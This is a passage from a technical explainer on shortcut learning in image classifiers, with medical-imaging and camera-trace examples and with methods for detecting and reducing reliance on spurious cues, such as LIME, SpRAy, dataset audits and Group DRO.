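The 0.931 in the last row looks like a large improvement, but the same network scored only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. The combined figure is higher because it includes comparisons between hospitals. Mount Sinai supplied about 91 per cent of the X-rays with pneumonia and 20 per cent of the others, so nearly three quarters of all comparisons set a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia against an NIH patient without it. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one gets all of those right without using the lungs at all. If ties count as half, its AUC is

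$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.91 - 0.20) \approx 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues tried such a rule on the test set and measured 0.861.

A network can easily work out which hospital an X-ray came from. Researchers trained one to do this, and it correctly identified the source of 99.95 per cent of the NIH's test X-rays, 99.98 per cent of Mount Sinai's and 95.6 per cent of Indiana's. The metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right was a strong cue, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

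Such differences exist even between departments of the same hospital. A network identified whether portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, without a single error in 6,254 images. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only afterwards. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent) than in the emergency department (32.8 per cent).

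A network that can identify the hospital may not use that information to predict pneumonia. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of patients, each with 10,000 from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. The overall pneumonia rate was 5 per cent in every set, and the sets differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai (%) | Pneumonia rate at NIH (%) | AUC, both hospitals together | AUC, Indiana |
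|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the network did on new patients from those hospitals, with no corresponding gain at Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut. It is less certain that the shortcut made the network worse at Indiana, because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia and the confidence intervals for the network's five scores there overlap.

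In the main experiment, the network trained on data from both hospitals scored highest of the three at Indiana, so combining the data did no visible harm. But the combined test set made the network look more accurate than it was there. With its threshold set to catch 95 per cent of pneumonia cases, the network raised false alarms on 29 per cent of the X-rays without pneumonia in the combined test set, but on 77 per cent of those at Indiana. The rate was also 77 per cent on the NIH's X-rays alone, so the combined test was misleading even about a hospital that had supplied training data.

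### COVID-19 from two archives

Early in the pandemic, many developers took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one public collection and X-rays of other patients from an older one. The source of an image therefore predicted its label perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on data assembled in this way. The AUC was above 0.99 on held-out images from the same collections but fell to about 0.7 on X-rays from other hospitals. Attribution maps often highlighted lettering and markers near the edges of the image, outside the lungs. The networks had probably learned something about the disease, since 0.7 is better than chance, but less than their results on the held-out images suggested.

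### Ink, chest drains and beer

A doctor who finds a mole suspicious may draw on the skin beside it with violet ink before surgery, so ink can be correlated with melanoma in a collection of skin photographs. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested how ink affected a commercial network, using images of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink.

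The network misclassified 17 of the 107 benign moles as melanoma without ink and 58 with it, so its specificity, the share of benign moles it got right, fell from 84.1 to 45.8 per cent. It found 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 with it. The comparison is unusually clean because the moles were the same in both conditions. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the marked images, the network misclassified only three benign moles, fewer than in the unmarked images, which suggests that the skin around a mole also affected the result.

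Treatment can also leave a cue. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a tube called a chest drain, which is much easier to see on an X-ray than the thin edge of the lung. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) found drains in about 80 per cent of the collapsed-lung images in the NIH's test set. A network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. The drain may not explain the whole gap, because treated and untreated patients may differ in other ways, such as the size of the collapse. But the network did worst on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

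An external test might not expose this shortcut, because doctors insert chest drains at other hospitals too. Zech and colleagues point out that a model that relies on a common medical practice may generalise well to other hospitals and still be of little clinical use.

In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether the patient avoided refried beans or beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Knee X-rays don't show what a patient eats or drinks, so the networks must have used features that correlate with diet. These may be traces of the clinic and its scanner, or they may be anatomical. If men drink more beer than women and have larger knees, a network could do better than chance from the bones alone. The experiment doesn't identify which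 cue the networks used, but it shows that a better-than-chance score establishes little about a medical claim.

In each of these cases, someone had to suspect ink, drains or scanners before testing for them, which is one reason researchers now build tools to audit medical datasets.

### Four scanners of the same model

In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is safe to combine data from several photoacoustic scanners of the same model. Photoacoustic imaging is a fairly new method that sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound waves that tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. It can show blood oxygenation without surgery.

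The researchers examined four devices of one model, the MSOT Acuity Echo. The devices differed in laser energy, sensor noise and the signal from the membrane on the probe. One had broken sensors that left streaks in the image. They then used calf scans of 295 people from two of the devices to study peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs.

Correcting the images for the known faults removed most of the visible differences, but a network trained to identify the device still had an AUC of 1.0. On patches of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1 per cent of the image, it reached 0.98 with six wavelengths of light and 0.74 with one. The disease was much harder to detect, with an AUC of about 0.77 from the whole image.

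Next they varied how strongly device and disease were associated in the training data, using the phi coefficient, which is 0 for no association and 1 or −1 for a perfect one. If half the people are patients and each device scans half the people, its size is the difference between two shares:

$$|\varphi| = \left|\,P(\text{device 1} \mid \text{patient}) - P(\text{device 1} \mid \text{healthy})\,\right|$$

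A value of 0.25 means that device 1 scanned 62.5 per cent of the patients and 37.5 per cent of the healthy people. An imbalance of that size could easily arise if two hospitals each recruit their own patients, and it was enough to produce a measurable bias. At 0.5, the disease classifier did well on test sets with the same association, but its AUC fell steadily as the association weakened or reversed. At 1, it classified everyone scanned on one device as ill and everyone scanned on the other as healthy. A classifier trained on data with no such association did about equally well on both devices.

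The two devices in the disease experiment were different versions of the same model, so some of their differences may not exist between identical scanners. The results also come from a single pair. But a hospital that replaces a sensor or updates its software halfway through a study could create a similar problem with one device, especially if it scans the patients first and the healthy volunteers later.

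### Noise in the diffraction pattern

X-ray diffraction has a similar problem outside medicine. Crystalline materials scatter X-rays into bright spots or rings called Bragg reflections, whose positions and strengths depend on how the atoms are arranged. A team at Case Western Reserve University led by Redad Mehdi trained two networks to estimate how much of a titanium alloy, Ti–6Al–4V, was in each of its two crystal forms. The study appeared in *Communications Materials* on 19 October 2026, according to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*.

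Two networks were trained first on ImageNet photographs and last on 250 real diffraction patterns. One was also trained on simulated patterns in between. Both were highly accurate in conventional tests, but robustness tests and attention maps indicated that the network trained without simulated patterns relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the other relied on the Bragg reflections.

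A likely reason is that the physics of the crystal determines a simulated pattern, so the reflections are the most useful thing to learn from it. The network had already learned a feature that worked before it was given patterns with real noise. The other network had only 250 real patterns, so little prevented it from using whatever differed between samples or measuring sessions. The noise may even carry some information about the alloy, but a new detector would change the noise without moving the reflections.

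### What an encoder retains about the camera

Ordinary photographs also carry traces, such as the JPEG and colour-filter grids in the flipped images. The networks that picked up those traces had been trained specifically to detect flips. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 47 general-purpose encoders also retain such traces. The encoders came from three families: networks trained on ImageNet labels, networks trained on images and captions (such as CLIP), and self-supervised networks (such as DINOv2), which learn from images alone.

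Researchers compressed, sharpened or resized ImageNet photographs by different amounts, then trained a linear probe on each image encoder's features to predict which setting had been used. With some encoders trained on captions, the probe was more than 80 per cent accurate for each of the three kinds of processing. Chance is 17 per cent for JPEG compression, which had six levels, and 33 per cent for the other two. Self-supervised encoders generally retained the least information about the processing.

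Testing whether a probe can identify the camera is harder, because people photograph different things with different cameras. A probe might detect birds and infer a long lens. The researchers therefore covered the central 95 per cent of each Flickr photograph, which left too little for the encoders to recognise objects, and used different photographers for training and testing. The probe still identified which of nine manufacturers made the camera with more than 20 per cent accuracy for every encoder trained on captions, and more than 30 per cent for some, compared with 11 per cent by chance. The encoders received only pixels, not the camera data in the image file.

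For a cleaner experiment, the team took 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair showed the same scene from the same angle, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Each photograph was then matched to the image with the most similar encoding, which should have been its partner. Encoders did worse when the wrong choices came from the same kind of camera as the query. One encoder that was otherwise nearly perfect fell below 85 per cent correct first choices. Its encodings of two different scenes from the same kind of camera could be more similar than its encodings of the same scene from both kinds.

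### Tying JPEG settings to classes

Ramos and colleagues suspected that self-supervised encoders retain less because their training alters the images more drastically. Largely the same team later argued in *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, August 2026) that encoders learn these traces because the traces correlate with the labels and captions. For example, among web images with recorded camera settings, football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

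To test the explanation, they controlled the strength of the association themselves. They combined 11 levels of JPEG quality with two ways of storing colour, which gave 22 settings, and randomly assigned one setting to each of ImageNet's thousand classes. They then recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability $p$ and a random setting otherwise. The quality levels were all fairly high, from 75 to 95 on JPEG's 100-point scale.

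Even at $p$ = 100 per cent, about 45 classes share each setting, so a guess based only on the setting would be right about 2 per cent of the time. But the setting rules out more than 900 of the thousand classes, so a network that can detect it has far fewer animals and objects to tell apart by their appearance.

The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on each version. Accuracy on the original test images hardly changed when the association was weak but fell clearly when it was strong. On test images recompressed by the same scheme as the training images, accuracy rose as the association got stronger. An ordinary held-out test would therefore have given the highest score to the network that relied most on the association.

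The traces also became easier to predict from the encoder as $p$ rose. At $p$ = 0, a linear probe predicted the JPEG setting only slightly better than chance. It was more accurate on an encoder trained on the original ImageNet, which suggests that ImageNet itself contains a weak association between JPEG settings and classes. As $p$ increased, the probe also became better at predicting resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, although these had not been tied to the classes. The network had apparently learned to use fine pixel patterns in general.

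Stojnić and colleagues found similar effects for camera settings when they trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million captioned images. Camera type most disrupted the encoders trained on the set with the strongest association between settings and topics, but the probes in this experiment gave no clear result.

#### Blur, colour and greyscale

Randomly altering the training images can also make the traces less useful. Blurring alone reduced sensitivity to compression and resizing, presumably because it removes fine patterns, but had little effect on sensitivity to the camera. Combining blur with random colour changes and conversion to greyscale reduced both kinds of sensitivity.

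The researchers also tried a fix for encoders that are already trained. They added one linear layer and trained it to keep the output close to the encoder's original output while making the JPEG setting hard for a classifier to predict.

The table shows results for a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet. Interference is the change in performance, in percentage points, when the trace switches from favouring the right answer to favouring wrong ones.

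| Treatment | JPEG level named (%) | Manufacturer named (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Interference from JPEG | Interference from camera type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 37.3 | 23.8 | 78.2 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Blur, colour changes and greyscale | 30.7 | 21.4 | 77.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Added linear layer | 31.2 | 19.4 | 77.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7 | 18.9 | 76.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

Altering the images roughly halved the interference and lowered accuracy by about one point. It also raised accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects from 26.4 to 30.0 per cent. Stojnić and colleagues attribute this gain to relying less on the traces, but a network trained partly on grey images should do better on sketches anyway.

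#### A use for the traces

The same sensitivity can help detect images made by AI. A generated image may look convincing but still differ from a camera's output in its fine pixel patterns. The networks trained with strong JPEG associations were noticeably better at separating generated images from real ones than the network trained on the original ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues think this partly explains why CLIP's output works well for this task.

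For this task the trace is arguably a core feature, since it comes from the process that the label describes. But a detector can still learn a shortcut. If the real images in a collection are JPEG files and the generated ones are not, it may learn to detect JPEG compression, and Ramos and colleagues cite evidence that such differences have distorted published evaluations. Generators may also reproduce the traces. A network trained only on Stable Diffusion images, all saved with the same JPEG settings, still learned to distinguish levels of compression about as well as one trained on real photographs.

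### When a trace does harm

A probe that can identify the camera from an encoder's output shows that the output contains this information, but not that the information affects the model's answers. Bender and colleagues use "detectability" for how easily a model can read a trace and "utility" for how much the trace helps to predict the label. In their scans, a device's trace was always detectable, but the disease classifier was biased only when the trace helped to predict the label in the training data.

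Ramos and colleagues found the same distinction with photographs. They classified each test image by the labels of the training images whose encodings were most similar to its own. When all the training images had one JPEG setting and the test image had another, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than when all the settings matched. Randomly mixing the settings lowered accuracy about as little. For the sensitive encoders, accuracy fell substantially when training images from the wrong classes had the test image's setting and those from the correct class did not. A robustness test that only compresses every test image will therefore miss most of the problem.

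Comparing a network's layers helps explain how a trace can be present without doing harm. In the ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet, the JPEG setting was easiest to read in the middle layers and became harder to read in the later ones. When setting and class were strongly associated, the setting kept getting easier to read through the later layers. Bender and colleagues similarly found that when device and disease were unrelated, the later layers carried less information about the device and more about the disease.

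A trace that is harmless in one model can become harmful when someone reuses the encoder. Suppose a hospital freezes a general encoder and trains a new last layer on a few hundred scans, and most of the ill patients were scanned on the newer machine. Even if the encoder never learned a link between scanners and disease, the new layer can learn one from the hospital's data, because the encoder's features make the scanner easy to identify. The risk is greatest when the disease is hard to see, as it was in the photoacoustic scans, because relying on the scanner then reduces training loss more than relying on signs of the disease.

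## How shortcuts are found

Several methods are designed to find shortcuts while relying less on someone guessing the right cue. They examine a model's individual decisions, its answers to edited images, patterns in its errors, or its training data.

### Explaining one decision

LIME, the program that made the maps in the wolf and husky experiment, needs no access to the inside of a classifier. It divides a photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, makes many copies with randomly chosen patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model $g$ that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are still visible. As *Why Should I Trust You?* describes, the fit minimises

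$$\sum_{z} e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $x$ is the original photograph, $z$ is a copy, $z'$ is the list of the copy's visible patches, and $f(z)$ is the classifier's probability for the class in question. The first factor makes copies closer to the original count more. LIME keeps only a few patches, and those with the largest weights form the map.

For example, suppose we apply LIME to the two-weight cow classifier from earlier, after one training step. Suppose also that LIME divides a photograph into a cow patch and a grass patch, and that greying out a patch sets its feature to zero.

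| Visible patches | Probability of "cow" (%) |
|---|---|
| Cow and grass | 99 |
| Grass only | 98 |
| Cow only | 62 |
| Neither | 50 |

If all four copies count equally, the fitted weight is about 42 percentage points for the grass and 6 for the cow, so the map correctly highlights the grass. But LIME can only identify cues that appear in some patches and not in others. The paper that introduced LIME gives the example of a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", which LIME cannot explain because the sepia tint is in every patch.

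Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, sort attribution methods into four families. Some hide parts of the image, some measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each pixel, some divide the output among the pixels, and some, like LIME, fit a simpler model. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output. It starts from the class score and works backwards through the network, and each unit passes its share to the units that fed it:

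$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

$R_i$ is the share of unit $i$, and $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$. If a unit with a share of 8 received 3 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes 6 back to the first and 2 to the second. Each unit passes back its whole share, so the pixels' shares add up to the original score.

Each map covers only one image. A classifier that relies on a watermark can produce sensible maps for every photograph without a watermark, so someone may have to look at many maps before noticing the problem.

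### Sorting thousands of maps

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep network with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises an image's local patterns as a long list of numbers. Both were accurate on the horse images in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. LRP maps for the network highlighted the horse and rider, but those for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carry a tag naming their source. Removing the tag lowered the classifier's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classification from "car" to "horse".

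The researchers first noticed the tag by looking at individual maps. To search a whole dataset, they developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy):

1. Compute an attribution map for every image of a class, and shrink the maps.
2. Measure how similar the maps are, and link each one to its nearest neighbours.
3. Use these links to place every map as a point in a space of a few dimensions, so that closely linked maps end up near each other.
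4. Group the points into clusters, and have a person look at each cluster.

SpRAy identified four ways the Fisher vector classifier recognised a horse: by the horse and rider, by the tag in upright photographs, by the tag in wide ones, and by hurdles and other riding equipment.

The aeroplane images are better evidence that SpRAy can find something new. The deep network needed square images, so software had padded the borders of the photographs. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. People had inspected maps for all 20 classes without noticing this, but SpRAy put these images in a separate cluster. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

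*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested SpRAy under harder conditions. Most of its datasets had 1,000 images, with only ten in each of the rarest groups. On artificial images of a square against a dark or bright background, SpRAy labelled the background almost perfectly. On photographs of faces, where the cue was a faint or bold watermark, only six of the 30 unsmiling faces it labelled as having the bold watermark actually had it. For four of the nine dataset versions, it gave no usable labels for at least one class. These included both versions in which the cue was the person's gender, which is spread across many small features of the face.

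Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand. They knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't know could have repeated some of the results.

However, labelling every image by a known cue is harder than noticing that a cue exists, and some of these failures seem to have revealed other cues. SpRAy grouped one set of tissue images by a black bar across part of the picture, which appeared in only one class. It grouped some of the faces by background colour. The study did not follow up either cue, so it is unknown how much the classifiers depended on them.

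### Editing the image

Editing an image is a more direct test than drawing a map, because it shows what the classifier predicts without the cue. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) introduced SPIRE, which does this for objects that tend to appear together. SPIRE needs a dataset such as COCO, in which annotators have outlined every object. For each pair of objects, such as a tennis racket and a person, it takes the photographs that contain both, covers the people, and measures how often the classifier's prediction about the racket changes. It ranks the pairs by this rate, and a user decides which are spurious.

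Hiding the people behind grey shapes changed the classifier's answer about the racket 63 per cent of the time. In unedited photographs, the classifier found the racket in 86.6 per cent of images with people and 41.2 per cent of those without. Either result could be misleading by itself. Grey shapes are unusual in photographs and may disturb the classifier whatever they hide, and rackets photographed without people may be harder to see for other reasons. It is unlikely that both results are accidents.

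SPIRE can also find cues that count against an object's presence, as when a classifier learns that a photograph with a cat contains no tie. In another case, it showed that an attribution map was misleading. The map suggested that the classifier ignored the tennis player when detecting rackets, but the classifier no longer found the racket when the player was hidden and still reported one when only the racket was hidden.

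LANCE, which Viraj Prabhu and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests a classifier on edited photographs without needing outlines of the objects in them. A captioning model describes a photograph, a language model changes one detail of the caption, such as the weather or the background, and an image generator edits the photograph to match. The classifier then classifies both versions. This method allows many more kinds of change than covering an object, but the generator may also alter things the caption didn't mention, making it unclear which change affected the answer.

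Counterfactual explainers start from the classifier and search for a small, realistic change to an image that changes its prediction. A person then looks at what changed. In the reproducibility study's example from the watermarked faces, the explainer had to change "not smiling" to "smiling". It left the mouth unchanged and made the watermark bolder.

### Looking for groups that fail

A classifier that uses people to find rackets will make many of its mistakes on rackets without people, so its errors can reveal the shortcut. If the images have group labels, computing the classifier's accuracy on each group is enough. Otherwise, a program has to propose the groups. Domino, a 2022 method from Stanford University, runs held-out images through an encoder such as CLIP. It clusters them by encoding, correct label and the classifier's prediction, so that a cluster tends to hold similar images with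 the same mistake. It then suggests a phrase to describe each cluster.

Such a search can find groups that look bad only by chance. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 5 per cent of all images, with no pattern to its errors, and someone divides the images into 200 clusters of 20. About three of the clusters will contain four or more errors by chance, an error rate of at least 20 per cent. A suspicious cluster therefore needs a check on new images of the same kind. Accuracy is also hard to measure on rare groups. In most of the datasets in the reproducibility study, each of the rarest groups had two validation images, so its measured accuracy could only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent.

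Even when a model really does fail on a group of images, the group alone does not show why. A model that misses rackets in images without people may be relying on people as a shortcut, or the rackets in those images may be small, half hidden or badly lit. The search also cannot find a shortcut if the held-out images contain no conflict examples, because the shortcut then causes no errors.

### Auditing the data

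In August 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* reported on G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. Mathias Unberath, one of its developers, gives the example of a dataset of images from two clinics. One clinic specialises in cancer, uses its own camera and often places a ruler beside a tumour. A model can learn to associate the ruler and the camera with cancer, but neither cue will help with a picture taken on a phone.

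Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, explain the procedure. It checks every attribute recorded with the images, such as the patient's age or the year, for the two properties that made the photoacoustic scanners risky. Utility is the information that an attribute $A$ gives about the label $Y$:

$$\text{utility} = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. The tool measures detectability by training a network to predict the attribute from the image and computing how much information the predictions give about its true value. If the disease is visible in the image, a network could predict the attribute by recognising the disease, so the tool trains a separate network on each class.

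The researchers applied it to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with malignant or benign as the label.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The highest-risk attributes, including the original image height, are not facts about the patient. The tool had resized all the images to the same dimensions, so a model could infer that height only from something else, perhaps traces of the camera or the clinic.

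In the simplest case, with two equally common classes and a yes-or-no attribute, a utility of only 0.05 means that the attribute agrees with the label about 63 per cent of the time. This is close to the imbalance that measurably biased the photoacoustic classifier. To estimate the possible damage, Drenkow and colleagues planted an artificial marker with the same utility in the images, trained a classifier, and tested it on images where the marker always indicated the wrong class. The AUC fell by about 0.2, which is a worst case because the marker was perfectly detectable.

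*Data AUDIT* (2023), a forerunner of the tool, reports that the approach reliably finds planted artefacts that are almost invisible, which is an advantage over methods that depend on someone looking at a picture. However, the audit runs before there is a disease classifier, so it measures a risk and not what any model does. It also covers only what someone has recorded. Drenkow and colleagues write that it would find chest drains and watermarks automatically, but it could do so only if the dataset recorded which images contain them. An expert also has to interpret the ranking, because an attribute such as age may be a legitimate reason to suspect cancer.

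### Can an explanation reveal a shortcut nobody suspects?

Snow, the cue in the wolf and husky experiment, is easy to recognise and suspect. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such explanations reveal a spurious correlation when the user does not know what to look for.

In one study, researchers added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. The images were X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. The researchers then added the same cue to images from other classes. A model counted as relying on the cue if it assigned more than 85 per cent of these images to the cue's class, and as normal if it assigned no more than 10 per cent.

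When an image contained the tag, attribution maps from the shortcut models usually highlighted it. But maps from normal models often highlighted it too, although those models did not use it. No attribution method worked reliably for the blurred background. A map can therefore miss a shortcut or indicate one that the model does not use.

In the second part, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) on whether they would recommend each one for use. The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious cues. Some participants saw SmoothGrad attribution maps. Others saw the training images that had most influenced a decision, or results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a model responds to a named concept such as stripes. The table gives the median ratings.

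| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut model, and TCAV requires someone to name the concept beforehand. Without a warning, maps and TCAV still made people somewhat more doubtful of the shortcut model, though not enough to reject it. Its median rating fell to 3, while the normal model's stayed at 4.

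Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied directly in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, asking whether the explanations contain information that people fail to see. For each planted cue, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal ones on small images of simple shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model had produced it, and tested it on models it had not seen in training. With attribution maps, the classifier was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time on one dataset and at least 98 per cent on the other. On the second dataset, it did almost as well with images that did not contain the cue, where a person would see nothing unusual.

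Attribution maps therefore do contain information about shortcuts, at least for simple shapes. But the researchers trained the second classifier on 70 models with a planted shortcut and 70 normal ones, then tested it on the same cue. Someone with a single finished model and no suspected shortcut has no such set of examples. The blue padding around the aeroplanes is a better answer to Adebayo and colleagues because nobody had planted or suspected it, though it is only one case. For most users, an attribution map can help check a suspected visible cue, preferably with an edited image to confirm the result.

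### Familiar cues in unfamiliar images

A common safeguard is a detector that flags images unlike the training data so that a person can check them. A simple version flags an image if the classifier's highest probability is low. Another measures how far the image's encoding is from those of the training images. Both can miss shortcut errors, because a conflict example often contains only familiar things in an unusual combination.

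A detector that flags low-probability predictions is least useful on the models that rely most on a shortcut. After one training step, the two-weight classifier gives a cow on sand a 97 per cent probability of being a camel, and a field with no animal in it a 98 per cent probability of being a cow. The detector flags neither. After 23 steps, the classifier relies less on the ground and gives the same cow on sand a 51 per cent probability of being a cow, which the detector would flag.

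Distances between encodings have a similar weakness. If an encoder mainly records the ground, its encoding of a cow on sand will be close to those of camels. An encoder that also records the animal in detail might place the cow on sand far from both classes, but it might do the same with a cow next to a tractor, which the classifier may label correctly. Distances are just as unreliable for a chair in a mirror, because the image patch that shows it looks like any other chair.

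### Auditing an imagined mole classifier

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of moles into melanoma and harmless. It learned from 10,000 photographs taken at two clinics with different cameras.

| | Melanoma | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer clinic | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| General clinic | 400 | 6,400 |

Half of the cancer clinic's photographs in each column show a ruler, and none of the general clinic's do. The classifier relies partly on the ruler and partly on the fine pixel pattern of the cancer clinic's camera, but its makers do not know this. It correctly classifies 93 per cent of held-out photographs from the same clinics.

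An audit of the data would flag the clinic as a possible shortcut before any training. Knowing the clinic removes about a quarter of the uncertainty about the diagnosis, and a network can probably read the clinic from the pixels. The audit would miss rulers unless someone had recorded them, and it could not show whether this classifier uses the clinic.

LIME would probably highlight the ruler in a photograph that has one. In other photographs it might highlight the mole and give false reassurance, because the camera's pattern covers the whole image and no single patch stands out. SpRAy has a good chance of clustering the ruler photographs, since they make up 40 per cent of the melanoma photographs, but it would be much less likely to isolate the camera's pattern.

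To confirm that the classifier uses the ruler, its makers could cover the ruler with matching skin in the photographs and count how often the classifier's answer changes. They should also cover an equally large patch of bare skin for comparison. If the answer changes in 30 per cent of cases when the ruler is covered and 4 per cent when bare skin is covered, the classifier is using the ruler. An image generator that redraws the whole photograph would be a poor choice because it could also remove the camera's pattern, and the makers would attribute the combined effect to the ruler.

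A search through the errors might find that the classifier catches 304 of 320 held-out melanomas from the cancer clinic but only 40 of 80 from the general clinic. This gap is alarming whatever its cause, but a shortcut may not fully explain it, because patients at a general clinic may have earlier melanomas that are harder to recognise. A detector of unfamiliar images would not help if the general clinic started including rulers in its photographs. A harmless mole beside a ruler contains nothing unfamiliar, so the detector would not flag it, and the classifier might call it melanoma.

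The camera is still only a suspected shortcut. To test this, the model's developers would have to photograph the same moles with both cameras and see whether the diagnosis changes.

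## Reducing reliance on a cue that has been labelled

Suppose the makers of the mole classifier have confirmed that it uses the ruler and have recorded which of their 10,000 photographs contain one. They could then change the mix of data, the training objective, the last layer or the images themselves so that the ruler stops being useful. Most of these methods need group labels for at least some of the images.

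### Balancing the groups

Ruler and diagnosis divide the photographs into four groups: 800 melanomas with a ruler, 1,200 melanomas without one, 800 harmless moles with a ruler and 7,200 without. Half of the moles beside a ruler are melanomas, compared with 14 per cent of the others. The simplest remedy gives each group the same total influence on the loss:

$$\hat{R}_w(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{g_i}\,\ell(f(x_i), y_i), \qquad w_g = \frac{N}{m\,n_g}$$

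Here $N$ is the number of images, $m$ the number of groups, $n_g$ the number of images in group $g$, and $g_i$ the group of image $i$. Each harmless mole with a ruler now counts nine times as much as one without, and the ruler no longer predicts the diagnosis.

In the two-weight cow classifier with equal groups, the first training step changes the weight on the ground by ½(0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 3), which is zero. The weight stays at zero in every later step because the effects of the photographs on familiar and misleading ground continue to cancel.

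Discarding images until all groups are the same size has a similar effect, but it can be wasteful. In Waterbirds, where birds are pasted onto land or water backgrounds, it would leave 224 of the 4,795 training images.

Giving rare groups extra weight stops helping once a network has memorised them, so Sagawa and colleagues tuned the length of training and the penalty on large parameters. Sampling all four groups equally often then gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0 per cent on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7 per cent for ERM after similar tuning.

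### Group DRO

Equal influence does not guarantee equal accuracy, since some groups are harder to classify than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted for large networks, tries to lower the loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L_g$ for its average loss on group $g$. Training only on the worst group at each step tends to be unstable, so the algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for every group and alternates between two updates:

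$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g$$

The first update multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows with that group's loss, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The second is an ordinary training step on the weighted loss. The step sizes $\eta$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the group weights and the model's parameters change, respectively.

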